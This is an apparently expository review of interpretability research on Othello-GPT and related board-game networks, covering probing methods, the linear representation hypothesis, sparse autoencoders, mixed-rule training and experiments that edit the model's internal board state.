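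Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity on the grounds that the control task is too easy to resemble natural language, since a simple lookup table can solve it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random network. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily the activations reveal the word, as well as on the power of the probe. Given these objections, high selectivity alone is weaker evidence that a network genuinely encodes a property than the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests.

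Control tasks do not transfer easily to Othello. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, notes that they suit properties of single words and are harder to design for properties of whole sentences. The Othello board likewise depends on the entire sequence of moves. Giving each move a random label would test whether a probe can identify the latest move, but would provide little evidence about whether it could work out a long series of flips.

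The relative linear probe is the best available answer to this objection in Othello. It has no hidden layer, so it cannot compute an exclusive-or, let alone trace captures through a game. Memorising training positions would also help it little, because in random games most test positions beyond the opening are new. If it reads the owner of nearly every disc correctly, the network has very probably done most of the computation already.

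### Information that the network does not use

Even when a probe only reads a property from the activations and does not help compute it, its success shows only that the information is present. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the training procedure, in which the network first learns its own task and the probe then learns a different task from the network's activations. This procedure does not test whether the network uses the property that the probe reads.

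Probes read about 73% of squares correctly from the activations of a randomly initialized Othello network, even though the network's top move is illegal more than nine times out of ten. The activations carry information about the moves because the moves were the input, but the network makes no effective use of it.

Trained networks can also carry information that their task does not require. Belinkov describes an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which a linguistic property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language network's activations and found that removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not always hurt performance much. But Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe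 to adjust a network's activations and improved its predictions on sentences designed to test subject–verb agreement, so that network evidently did use the information the probe had found.

These results favour testing each case by experiment, which for Othello-GPT means editing the activations.

Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous. Researchers must choose a property before they train the probe, and Belinkov notes that they often take failure to mean that the property is absent or unusable. The linear probes for black and white failed, although another linear probe could read almost the whole position from the same network. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against imposing categories that seem natural to people. They later found that linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped, which probing for the board alone would not have revealed. These probes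 reached an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of up to 97.1 out of 100.

### Comparing networks without board labels

Yuan and Søgaard tried to avoid these difficulties by comparing networks with one another. They objected that a probe can rely on spurious correlations, and that it does not show how information is arranged across the whole network, so it misses properties such as the spatial relations between squares. They adapted a technique from machine translation, where researchers match the word vectors of two languages, assuming that both have a similar overall structure.

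Their seven models were GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For pairs of these models, Yuan and Søgaard collected the final-layer activations $F_1$ and $F_2$ and looked for a matrix $W$ that maps one set onto the other:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

In the supervised version, the algorithm has 1,000 games for which it knows which activations belong to the same moves in both models. The unsupervised version has no such pairs and proceeds as follows:

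1. It starts with a random $W$ and trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the mapped activations of the first model from the activations of the second.
2. It adjusts $W$ to make the discriminator fail, which brings the two sets of activations into a similar overall arrangement.
3. It pairs the activations that now match best, finds the $W$ that fits these pairs most closely, and repeats this step to refine the result.

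Yuan and Søgaard then measured the average cosine similarity between the aligned activations. This measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 100% for identical directions. For random-play games, they report:

| Models | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Bart and T5 | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 77.2% | 82.6% |
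| Bart and Mistral | 79.1% | 97.2% |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 80.1% | 84.9% |

The abstract makes the stronger claim that all the models achieve "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding". The introduction explains this as the ability to identify the right positions on a board without any examples linking moves to squares. The scores in the table measure the similarity between two models' activations, without comparing either model's activations with a board. They therefore do not support the 99% figure as a measure of how accurately a model represents the board.

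Because the algorithm never receives a board, it cannot learn to compute one, as a probe might, and the researchers do not have to choose between absolute and relative labels. For the same reason, though, a high score does not show what the models have in common. All of them received the same moves and were trained to predict the same continuations. Their final layers could be similar because they contain similar predictions, or because they encode which squares the players have used and how far the game has progressed. Yuan and Søgaard do not report alignment scores for untrained models, which would show how much similarity arises without learning. They also do not edit the activations, so they do not test whether the models use the information they share.

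In three of the seven pairs, the unsupervised method scored higher than the supervised one, although only the supervised method used the correct matches, so it is unclear how closely the score tracks correct alignment. The models in the table were trained on only 20,000 games each, and models trained on that many random games chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. High similarity between the models in the table is therefore weak evidence that they shared an accurate representation of the board.

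Yuan and Søgaard also looked directly for spatial structure. In the examples they discuss, the square whose embedding was most similar to the predicted move's was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learn which squares are neighbours, but they could learn that from the order of moves alone, since every new disc is placed next to an occupied square. Li and colleagues had earlier plotted their probe weights in three dimensions and found that neighbouring squares formed a recognisable grid. Probes on the random network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one, so some of the pattern appears even without training on Othello.

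## Whether the board representation is linear

### Three claims under one name

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Each direction is a fixed vector, and a feature's strength is how far the activation extends along it. Nanda and colleagues trace the idea to work on word vectors that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. In such vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to that between "man" and "woman". Othello-GPT became a standard example of the hypothesis because a linear probe can recover nearly the whole board from its activations when each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty".

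The term "linear representation hypothesis" now covers several claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022. The survey separates a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute because it allows any given feature to be an exception.

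Even for a single feature, such as who owns the disc on C4, "linear" can mean three things:

- A linear probe can read the feature from the activations.
- Adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the feature, as judged by the network's output.
- The network's own later layers read the feature by taking a weighted sum of the activation.

None of these guarantees the others. A probe can read information that the network never uses, and adding a vector can change the output even if later layers process the feature nonlinearly.

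In Othello, the relative probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, and Nanda and colleagues changed the predicted moves by adding the probe's directions to the residual stream. These results are more direct evidence that linear methods can decode and edit the board state than that the network itself uses a linear representation. Every attention head and MLP layer starts by multiplying the normalised activation by a matrix, which computes weighted sums. This makes linear features easy to use, but it doesn't show that later layers use the ones the probe found.

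In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board in the model's activations. They trained a linear probe for each square on activations from the second half of the network, and it scored 99.4% on 10,000 test games. They then removed the part of the activations along the probe's directions for that square (two directions are enough to separate three labels) and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. If later layers read a square's content with a weighted sum, they must therefore rely on much the same directions as the probe. The 33% figure is puzzling, since always answering "empty" would normally score higher. The test also doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy.

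The network's weights provide evidence for one label, "empty". Nanda and colleagues calculated the vector that a first-layer attention head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a given move, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, as expected if the heads record which squares the players have used. After this first attention step, the probe could tell empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time. The "empty" direction is therefore close to one that the network writes along, although this does not show how later layers use it.

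### Does linearity depend on the labels?

Linear probes fail when pieces are labeled black or white but succeed when they are labeled as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, so whether the board representation counts as linear depends on how researchers label the pieces.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with an analogy from physics, which Wattenberg contributed. Suppose a network has a perfect model of the physical world, and researchers find a unit whose square root is the distance $d$ between two objects. The unit's value is then $d^2$. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear. But the network might be computing gravity, which by Newton's law depends on $d^2$:

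$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{d^2}$$

A researcher looking for squared distance would find it directly in the unit and call the representation linear. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

The claim that the network represents the Othello board linearly is testable because the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" come from the rules of the game, and the same three labels work for all 64 squares and on every turn. A linear probe for them could have failed, as the one for black and white did. If researchers could choose any feature after seeing the activations, the claim would be trivially true. Every weighted sum of an activation is some function of the moves played so far, so they could always define a "feature" that the network represents linearly.

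The linear probe for black and white fails, so Othello-GPT evidently has no linear directions for colour. A network could store both owner and colour linearly, with separate directions for each, and both probes would then succeed. In Othello-GPT, a unit in a later layer can therefore respond to "my disc on C4" after one weighted sum, but not to "a black disc on C4" on every turn.

The choice of labels also affects edits. To make the disc on C4 black on every turn, researchers would have to reverse the added vector each time.

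Linearity is therefore relative to a labelling, but once someone has fixed the labels, the claim can be true or false. Lee, Canby and colleagues build this into a definition. They require a claim of linearity to specify a model, a layer $l$, a feature $y$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ keep the average error of a linear probe within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

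$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathrm{error}\left(W h^{l}(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h^l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the input $x$. For Othello-GPT, the claim would be that the late layers of the network trained on random games linearly represent the owner of each square, over random legal games, with an error of about 0.4%. At that tolerance, the claim would be false for the colour of each square instead of its owner, or for the first layer instead of the late ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues also ask authors to say whether they mean that a feature becomes readable or that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

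This definition leaves open which features are worth testing. For Othello, the best argument for testing "mine" and "yours" is that the game is symmetric between the two players.

It is still unclear why the representation should be linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues review mathematical arguments that the usual training method promotes linear structure, but these arguments cover only the last layer, and the Othello board is already readable halfway through the network. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear features are convenient because each unit can select its own subset of them by matrix multiplication, but they leave a full explanation to future work.

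### Tensor product probes

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with the three labels. Nothing in the probe connects the direction for "mine on C4" with the one for "mine on D4" or "yours on C4". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions are built from a smaller set of shared parts.

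Their probe is based on tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to store which item fills which role. In Othello, the roles are squares and the items are the three labels. The probe classifies a square in four steps:

1. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a trained matrix $M$ and arranges the result as a table $B$ with 52 rows and 2 columns, called the *binding matrix*. This table changes with every position.
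2. It looks up the vector $r_s$ for the square, which has 52 numbers and stays the same in every position.
3. It looks up the vector $f_c$ for each label, which has two numbers and is the same for every square.
4. It computes the score $r_s^\top B f_c$ for each of the three labels and applies the softmax function.

To see how this recovers the right label, suppose that $B$ stores the board as a sum with one term per square, where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$:

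$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

If the square vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying by $r_s$ removes every term except the one for square $s$. The score is then $f_{y(s)} \cdot f_c$. With three label vectors of length one spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, the correct label scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. But 64 square vectors cannot all be at right angles in 52 dimensions, so the terms interfere, and training has to keep the interference small.

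The score multiplies three quantities, but only $B$ depends on the activation, and it does so linearly. Each score is therefore a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The structured probe is a linear probe whose 192 directions must share parts, so it can't compute an exclusive-or or any other function that an ordinary linear probe can't.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg report 99% accuracy for this probe with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Much of the difference comes from redundancy in the linear probe. Adding the same vector to all three directions for a square leaves the softmax unchanged, so two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters, are enough. The structured probe has about 14% fewer parameters than that.

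Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg multiplied out the structured probe's parts to get one direction for each square and label, then compared these directions with those of linear probes they had trained separately. With 64 numbers per square vector, the two sets matched almost perfectly, as expected, because each square can then have its own dimension and the structured probe only rewrites the linear one. With 56 numbers, the probe has to compress, but the cosine similarities were still high. Edits built from the structured probe also changed the predicted moves with almost no errors, although the researchers chose the edit strength separately for each test position.

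They also tested whether a low-rank compression of the linear probe would do as well as the structured probe, using truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank. At rank 80, the compressed probe had about as many parameters as the structured probe but was only 85% accurate. It needed rank 120, and about 50% more parameters, to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the structured probe, because its parts were trained for accuracy while the decomposition only approximates the original weights.

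The stronger evidence of shared structure is in the square vectors. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounts for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg repeated this measurement on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its label. For real boards encoded this way, distance accounted for 24% of the variation, so the statistics of Othello positions explain only part of the pattern.

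Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, refitted both kinds of probe to Othello-GPT under identical conditions. The structured probe was right on 99.20% of squares and the linear probe on 99.37%, so the compression slightly reduces accuracy. They also point out that the structured probe's parts are not unique, since an opposite change to $M$ can cancel a change to the label vectors. From one training run to another, the angle between label vectors varied from 104.5 to 131.3 degrees with no change in accuracy. The individual vectors therefore can't be taken as the network's own, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products. Their result shows that a list of independent directions leaves out relations between squares that the activations contain.

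### Sparse autoencoders

All these probes depend on labels that researchers supply. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a list of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

The coefficients $a_i(x)$ are never negative, and training penalises large coefficients so that most are zero for any one activation. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a *feature* of the autoencoder. If the network stores the board as directions that are natural units of its computation, some of these features might correspond to single squares.

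Board games allow a direct check. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network of the same size that had learned from 16 million human games. The autoencoders had 4,096 or 8,192 features and took activations from after the sixth layer as input. They counted a feature as "on" when it exceeded a set fraction of its maximum value, and scored the autoencoders in two ways.

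*Coverage* measures how well single features match single facts about the board, such as "my disc is on C4". For each fact, Karvonen and colleagues found the feature that predicted it with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores over all the facts.

*Board reconstruction* measures how well the features together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers listed for each feature the facts about the board that were true at least 95% of the times the feature was on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was present whenever any feature with that piece on its list was on, and calculated the F1 score for the board. They left out empty squares and, in chess, pieces on their starting squares, whose presence early in a game is easy to guess from the length of the text.

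The best scores, out of 1, were:

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders seem to pick up something the networks learned, since their reconstruction scores on random networks are very low. They recover most of the Othello board but less than linear probes do, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that they miss some of the information in the activations. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives lower chess scores, 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage, so the gap with linear probes in chess may be larger than the table shows.

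Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features stand for combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates both pieces but misses every position that has only one of them. The penalty on coefficients may encourage this. An Othello board halfway through a game has more than 30 discs, and describing each with its own feature would require more than 30 nonzero coefficients. A few features for common groups of discs would incur a smaller penalty. Low coverage is therefore only weak evidence that single squares are the wrong units for describing the network.

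The autoencoders do support the relative labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features usually described the position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so "my king is pinned" fit better than "the white king is pinned". One chess feature was on for a knight on e2 when Black was to move, and for a knight on e7 when White was. They suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. If so, the network also represents some squares relative to the player, and a probe for "knight on e2" would misrepresent that feature. But these are interpretations of individual examples, and the scores in the table cannot confirm them for chess because the researchers scored only positions with White to move.

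Linear probes also predict some properties of chess positions less accurately than others. Of 15 properties that Karvonen and colleagues tested, six had F1 scores below 0.95, including pins (0.67), forks (0.68) and whether the player could capture the opponent's queen (0.66). All three depend on how several pieces are placed relative to each other. The researchers suggest that the network does not represent these properties linearly, but say that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all.

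Later designs have not clearly closed the gap. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested a new type on the chess network and found that the types' best scores were fairly similar. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello-GPT, using autoencoders released by Karvonen and colleagues for five of them. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Cao and colleagues chose autoencoders with similar numbers of active features (about 180 to 260 per activation) rather than each type's highest-scoring version, so these figures may understate each type's best score.

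### One network trained on two games

The results so far concern networks trained on a single set of rules. Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million games of each, to find out whether a network would build two separate boards or share one. Each mixture below combines standard Othello with one variant:

- In *NoMidFlip*, only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line flip. If a move encloses four discs, the middle two keep their colour.
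- In *DelFlank*, the starting discs are spread out, a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, and enclosed discs leave the board.
- In *Iago*, the rules are those of Othello, but each square has a different token.

For each mixed network, Chawla and colleagues trained one linear probe on Othello games and another on games of the variant, both with relative labels. They measured the cosine similarity between matching directions in the two probes, such as the two for "mine on C3". They repeated the comparison after a *Procrustes alignment*, which finds the single rotation that brings one set of directions as close as possible to the other.

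| Directions compared with Othello's | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The random baseline is high after rotation because, with 192 directions in 512 dimensions, a rotation has a lot of freedom to improve the match. The figures for DelFlank and Iago are well above this baseline, so the method alone does not explain the similarity.

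The Othello and Iago boards are nearly identical if a rotated copy counts as the same representation, but unrelated if only identical directions count. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

A further experiment shows that the network's later layers can process rotated Othello activations as if they represented an Iago board. Chawla and colleagues estimated a single rotation from paired Othello and Iago activations, then gave the network new Othello games and rotated its activations at one layer. When they did this at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9 on those moves, on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is a uniform guess.

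For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, Chawla and colleagues tested whether a probe from one game could be used to edit the board in the other. Adding directions from the wrong game's probe changed the predicted moves almost as accurately as adding the right ones. This is easy to explain for NoMidFlip, whose directions are nearly identical to Othello's. For DelFlank, the similarity is 0.67, so a vector added along the Othello direction also moves the activation 0.67 times as far along the DelFlank direction. A large enough edit can therefore succeed even though the directions differ. Successful editing shows that the network's representations of the two boards overlap substantially, but not that they are identical.

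A shared board is difficult for the network because the same moves can be legal in both games yet produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the Othello and NoMidFlip directions for a square differ more when the square's state is more likely to differ between the two games. By the last layer, that probability accounted for 95% of the variation in the directions' similarity. The directions for "empty" were almost the same throughout, as expected, because a square that a player has used stays occupied in both games.

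Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles squares where the two games differ to a short path. The MLP layer in layer 4 writes a strong signal on these squares and almost none elsewhere, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the signal to that layer's MLP. They tested this path on moves that are legal in only one of the two games, after openings that fit both. Othello's share of the probability on such moves was 0.48. Editing the path in one direction raised it to 0.68, and editing it in the other cut it to 0.01. Editing the next most important attention head in layer 5 had no effect. The network appears to keep one largely shared board and a separate signal for the squares where the rules conflict, which explains why edits carry over between games. Each network was trained only once, so the researchers could not check how much these details vary between training runs.

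Whether linear probes can recover the board can also depend on the input games. The DelFlank probes are accurate on random DelFlank games, but few of those games would stay legal in Othello for long. Chawla and colleagues expect at most one of the 20 million DelFlank training games to still be legal in Othello after about 12 moves. On sequences legal in both games, the DelFlank probe's accuracy in layer 5 fell to about 67%, while the Othello probe classified about 99% of squares correctly. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network had largely settled on the Othello board and that its representation of the DelFlank board had degraded. Since they used only linear probes, some of the missing information could still be present in nonlinear form.

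## Editing the board inside Othello models

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations to find out whether the model uses the board that probes can read. Other researchers have since repeated the test with simpler edits and looked for cases where it fails.

### One edit, step by step

In the earlier example, the game C4, C3, E6, C5 on the official board leaves white discs on C3, C4, C5 and D4 and black discs on D5, E4, E5 and E6, with Black to move. Black's legal moves are B2, B3, B4, B5 and D3. D3 is legal because it encloses the white disc on D4. If that disc were black, D3 would enclose nothing, but B6 would enclose the white disc on C5, between B6 and D4. The legal moves would then be B2, B3, B4, B5 and B6.

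An edit tests whether the network's predictions depend on D4 in the same way:

1. Give the network the four moves and pause the run after a chosen layer.
2. Take the activation for the latest move, C5, from which the network will predict the next move. At this point, the probe reports a white disc on D4.
3. Change the activation until the probe reports a black disc there.
4. Run the remaining layers. Many methods repeat the change after each of them.
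5. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

The input is still C4, C3, E6, C5. If the later layers use the information that the probe reads to predict moves, D3 should lose nearly all its probability and B6 should become about as probable as the other legal moves. If they use other information, the predictions should stay the same or become disordered.

To score an edit, Li and colleagues take the $N$ moves with the highest probability, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They count the illegal moves on this list (false positives) and the legal moves missing from it (false negatives), and add the two numbers. In the example, $N$ is five:

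| Top five predictions | False positives | False negatives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2, B3, B4, B5, D3 | D3 | B6 | 2 |
| B2, B3, B4, C6, D3 | C6, D3 | B5, B6 | 4 |
| B2, B3, B4, B5, B6 | none | none | 0 |

The first row shows an edit that has no effect. The null baseline is the average error when the unedited network's predictions are scored against the edited board. The second row shows an edit that damages the predictions, and the third shows a perfect edit.

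The list always has exactly $N$ moves, so each illegal move on it takes the place of a legal one and adds two to the error. An average error of 0.12 therefore means that the list was perfect in at least 94% of cases.

The null baseline matters because editing one disc changes few of the legal moves. In Li and colleagues' tests, the legal moves before and after the edit differed by 2.12 squares on average, so an edit that had no effect on the network would still leave most of its predicted moves correct. Their null baselines are somewhat higher than 2.12, probably because the measure can count one changed move as two errors. If an edit only makes one move illegal, the unedited network may still list that move and leave out a legal one.

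### Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe for black, white and empty. They reversed the training procedure: they held the probe $p$ fixed, measured its cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$ against the desired board $B'$, and adjusted the activation $x$ instead:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

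The derivative gives how much a small change in each of the activation's 512 numbers would affect the loss, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Repeated steps move the activation until the probe's output indicates the new disc. The choice of optimiser, step size and number of steps made little difference.

Li and colleagues first edited the activation after layer 4. They let layer 5 run on the result, edited again, and continued in this way to layer 8, so each test involved five edits. They prepared 1,000 cases in which the edited board was reachable by legal play and 1,000 in which it was not, each with a single changed square. The average errors were:

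| Edited boards | Null baseline | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

At most 60 of the reachable cases and 30 of the unreachable ones had any error. Two other measures, one based on the full probability distribution, showed a similar pattern.

Since one activation encodes all 64 squares, editing one square might also change others. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising changes in the probe's reading of the other 63 squares, but the penalty gave no clear benefit. In a test that started at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its weight.

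Nanda was wary of editing the board with gradient descent, because such a powerful method can easily push a network far from its normal functioning. He still considered the result very strong evidence, because the later layers had to compute legal moves from the edited board, which is not trivial.

### Boards that no game can reach

Changing a single disc can produce a board that never occurs in a game. After Black's first move, for example, the board always has four black discs and one white one. Changing one of the black discs to white leaves three black and two white, a position that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The rules still determine which moves would be legal on such a board.

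An edit that produces a reachable board might work only because the network has stored suitable replies for common positions. In the example above, turning D4 black produces the same board as the game C4, C5, E6, C3, so the edit might cause the network to retrieve the replies for that game. No game produces an unreachable board, so the training data can't have included one, and the later layers must work out the legal moves from the contents of individual squares or smaller groups of them.

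The result is good evidence that the network generalises to new boards when it converts a board into moves, but the test has two limits. First, every edited board is only one square different from a board reached by legal play. A move's legality depends on the lines of discs that run out from its square, and most of those lines would be familiar even on an unreachable board. A network could therefore pass this test by learning a separate rule for each common line of discs, without learning one general rule for captures. Second, the network never had to work out an unreachable board from a list of moves, because no legal moves lead to one, so the test doesn't measure how well the earlier layers track the board in unusual games.

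The error was lower on unreachable boards than on reachable ones, but this is weak evidence that unreachable boards are easier for the network, because the two sets contain different positions and the gap is about 60 errors over 1,000 cases.

### Adding a direction to the activation

A much simpler edit became possible once Nanda had found that a linear probe could read each disc as "mine" or "yours". For each square, he took the difference between the probe's directions for the two labels and scaled it to a vector $d$ of length one. The product $x \cdot d$ measures how far the activation extends towards "mine" or, if it is negative, towards "yours". Nanda reversed its sign and multiplied it by a chosen factor $k$:

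$$x' = x - (1 + k)(x \cdot d)\,d$$

With $k = 1$, this reverses the sign of the activation's component along $d$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. Nanda made the edit at only one layer, usually after layer 4, and his first attempt worked. In later examples, he had to adjust $k$, trying values between 0 and 16, and one edit worked well only when made after layer 3. Flipping two discs at once had a weaker effect.

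Moves that the edit made legal also tended to get a lower probability than moves that were already legal. Nanda says legal moves in these games have a log probability of about −2 (about 14%) and illegal ones about −11 (0.002%). He considers a rise from −11 to −4 (about 2%) a major effect, though not a perfect edit. Dropout may be one reason for the shortfall. This training method randomly switches off parts of the network, which tends to make the network store information redundantly, so an edit along one direction might leave other traces of the original disc in place. Nanda tried only a few examples and calls these edits the weakest part of his investigation.

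Nanda and colleagues then tested linear edits systematically, with the error measure that Li and colleagues had used and 1,000 cases of each kind. They added the probe's direction $d_{s,c}$ for the chosen square $s$ and its new label $c$ to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_{s,c}$$

To turn an opponent's disc on D4 into the player's own, they added the vector for "mine on D4". They also tested a change that Li and colleagues had not, erasing a disc by adding the vector for "empty". The average errors were:

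| Method | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit (null baseline) | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent, nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Vector addition works at least as well as gradient descent, which is important because vector addition gives the researcher much less freedom. Gradient descent can search all 512 dimensions for a change that satisfies the probe, while vector addition changes the activation along one direction, which the probe's training has already fixed. The researcher chooses only the strength $\alpha$.

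In a legal game, nobody plays on the same square twice, so a network can do well in training by ruling out every move already in its input. Erasing a disc, however, may make its square a legal move on the edited board. The test cases probably include many such squares, although Nanda and colleagues do not report them separately. The average error of 0.02 after erasures means that at most about 1% of cases can contain a wrong prediction, so the network seems to rely on its representation of a square as empty even when the input lists a move there.

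Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of whether the latest move had flipped a disc. They chose a flipped disc and subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for its square. If the network used this information to update its board, it should then have predicted moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average error was 0.486, against a null baseline of 1.686. The edit therefore affects the predicted moves, but it is less reliable than editing the disc's owner.

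Researchers can also edit several squares at once by adding the vectors together. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg did this with almost no errors, again tuning the strengths for each test case.

### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues record the probability $p_0$ that the network gives to a move, edit one square $s$, record the new probability $p_s$, and calculate the square's importance:

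$$S_s = p_0 - p_s$$

They repeat this for each square and colour the board according to the results. They call the picture a *latent saliency map* because it measures the effect of changing the network's internal board rather than its input. This map can attribute a prediction to the disc on D4, which has no token in the input, while a map of the input could only attribute it to earlier moves.

In the game above, Black can play B4 because C4 and D4 are white and E4 is black. Turning C4 black or E4 white would make the move illegal, but turning D4 black would not, since B4 would still enclose C4. A correct map for B4 should therefore highlight C4 and E4 but not D4, even though the move flips D4. Li and colleagues found this pattern in their maps. When a move flipped several discs in a row, only the first of those discs appeared to matter.

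The method also misses lines that matter when a move is legal for more than one reason. If a move encloses discs in two directions, it stays legal when an edit blocks either one, so neither line appears important, even though blocking both would make the move illegal. Li and colleagues don't suggest a solution, which would require editing several squares at once.

For the network trained on random games, the maps highlighted the squares that made the chosen move legal and few others. For the network trained on championship games, they also highlighted many other squares. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert players consider much more of the board than the discs that make a move legal. That explanation is plausible, but the board state was harder to probe in the championship network, so some of the extra highlighting could come from less precise edits.

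### Why later layers undo an edit

Most of these methods repeat the edit at several layers because later layers tend to undo it. Li and colleagues show this in a case where they changed a disc on C4 to black after layer 5. The probe's output for C4 was black immediately after the edit but returned to the original colour after layer 6. They repeated the edit at each layer, and eventually the later layers stopped reversing it.

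The network can restore the disc because the edit changes only the activation for the latest move. At each layer, attention also draws on the activations for all earlier moves, which still contain information about the real game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe this as a leak of unedited information into later layers in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They think editing the activations for every move at a single layer might work as well as repeated edits, but nobody had developed a method for doing so.

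Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. They also consider that the network may repair itself, as other researchers have observed in language models whose later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones.

The result also depends on the layer where editing starts. Li and colleagues found that starting too early disturbs layers in which the board representation is not yet reliable. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but the predicted moves did not change to match it. They attribute this to the network having too few layers left to work out new moves.

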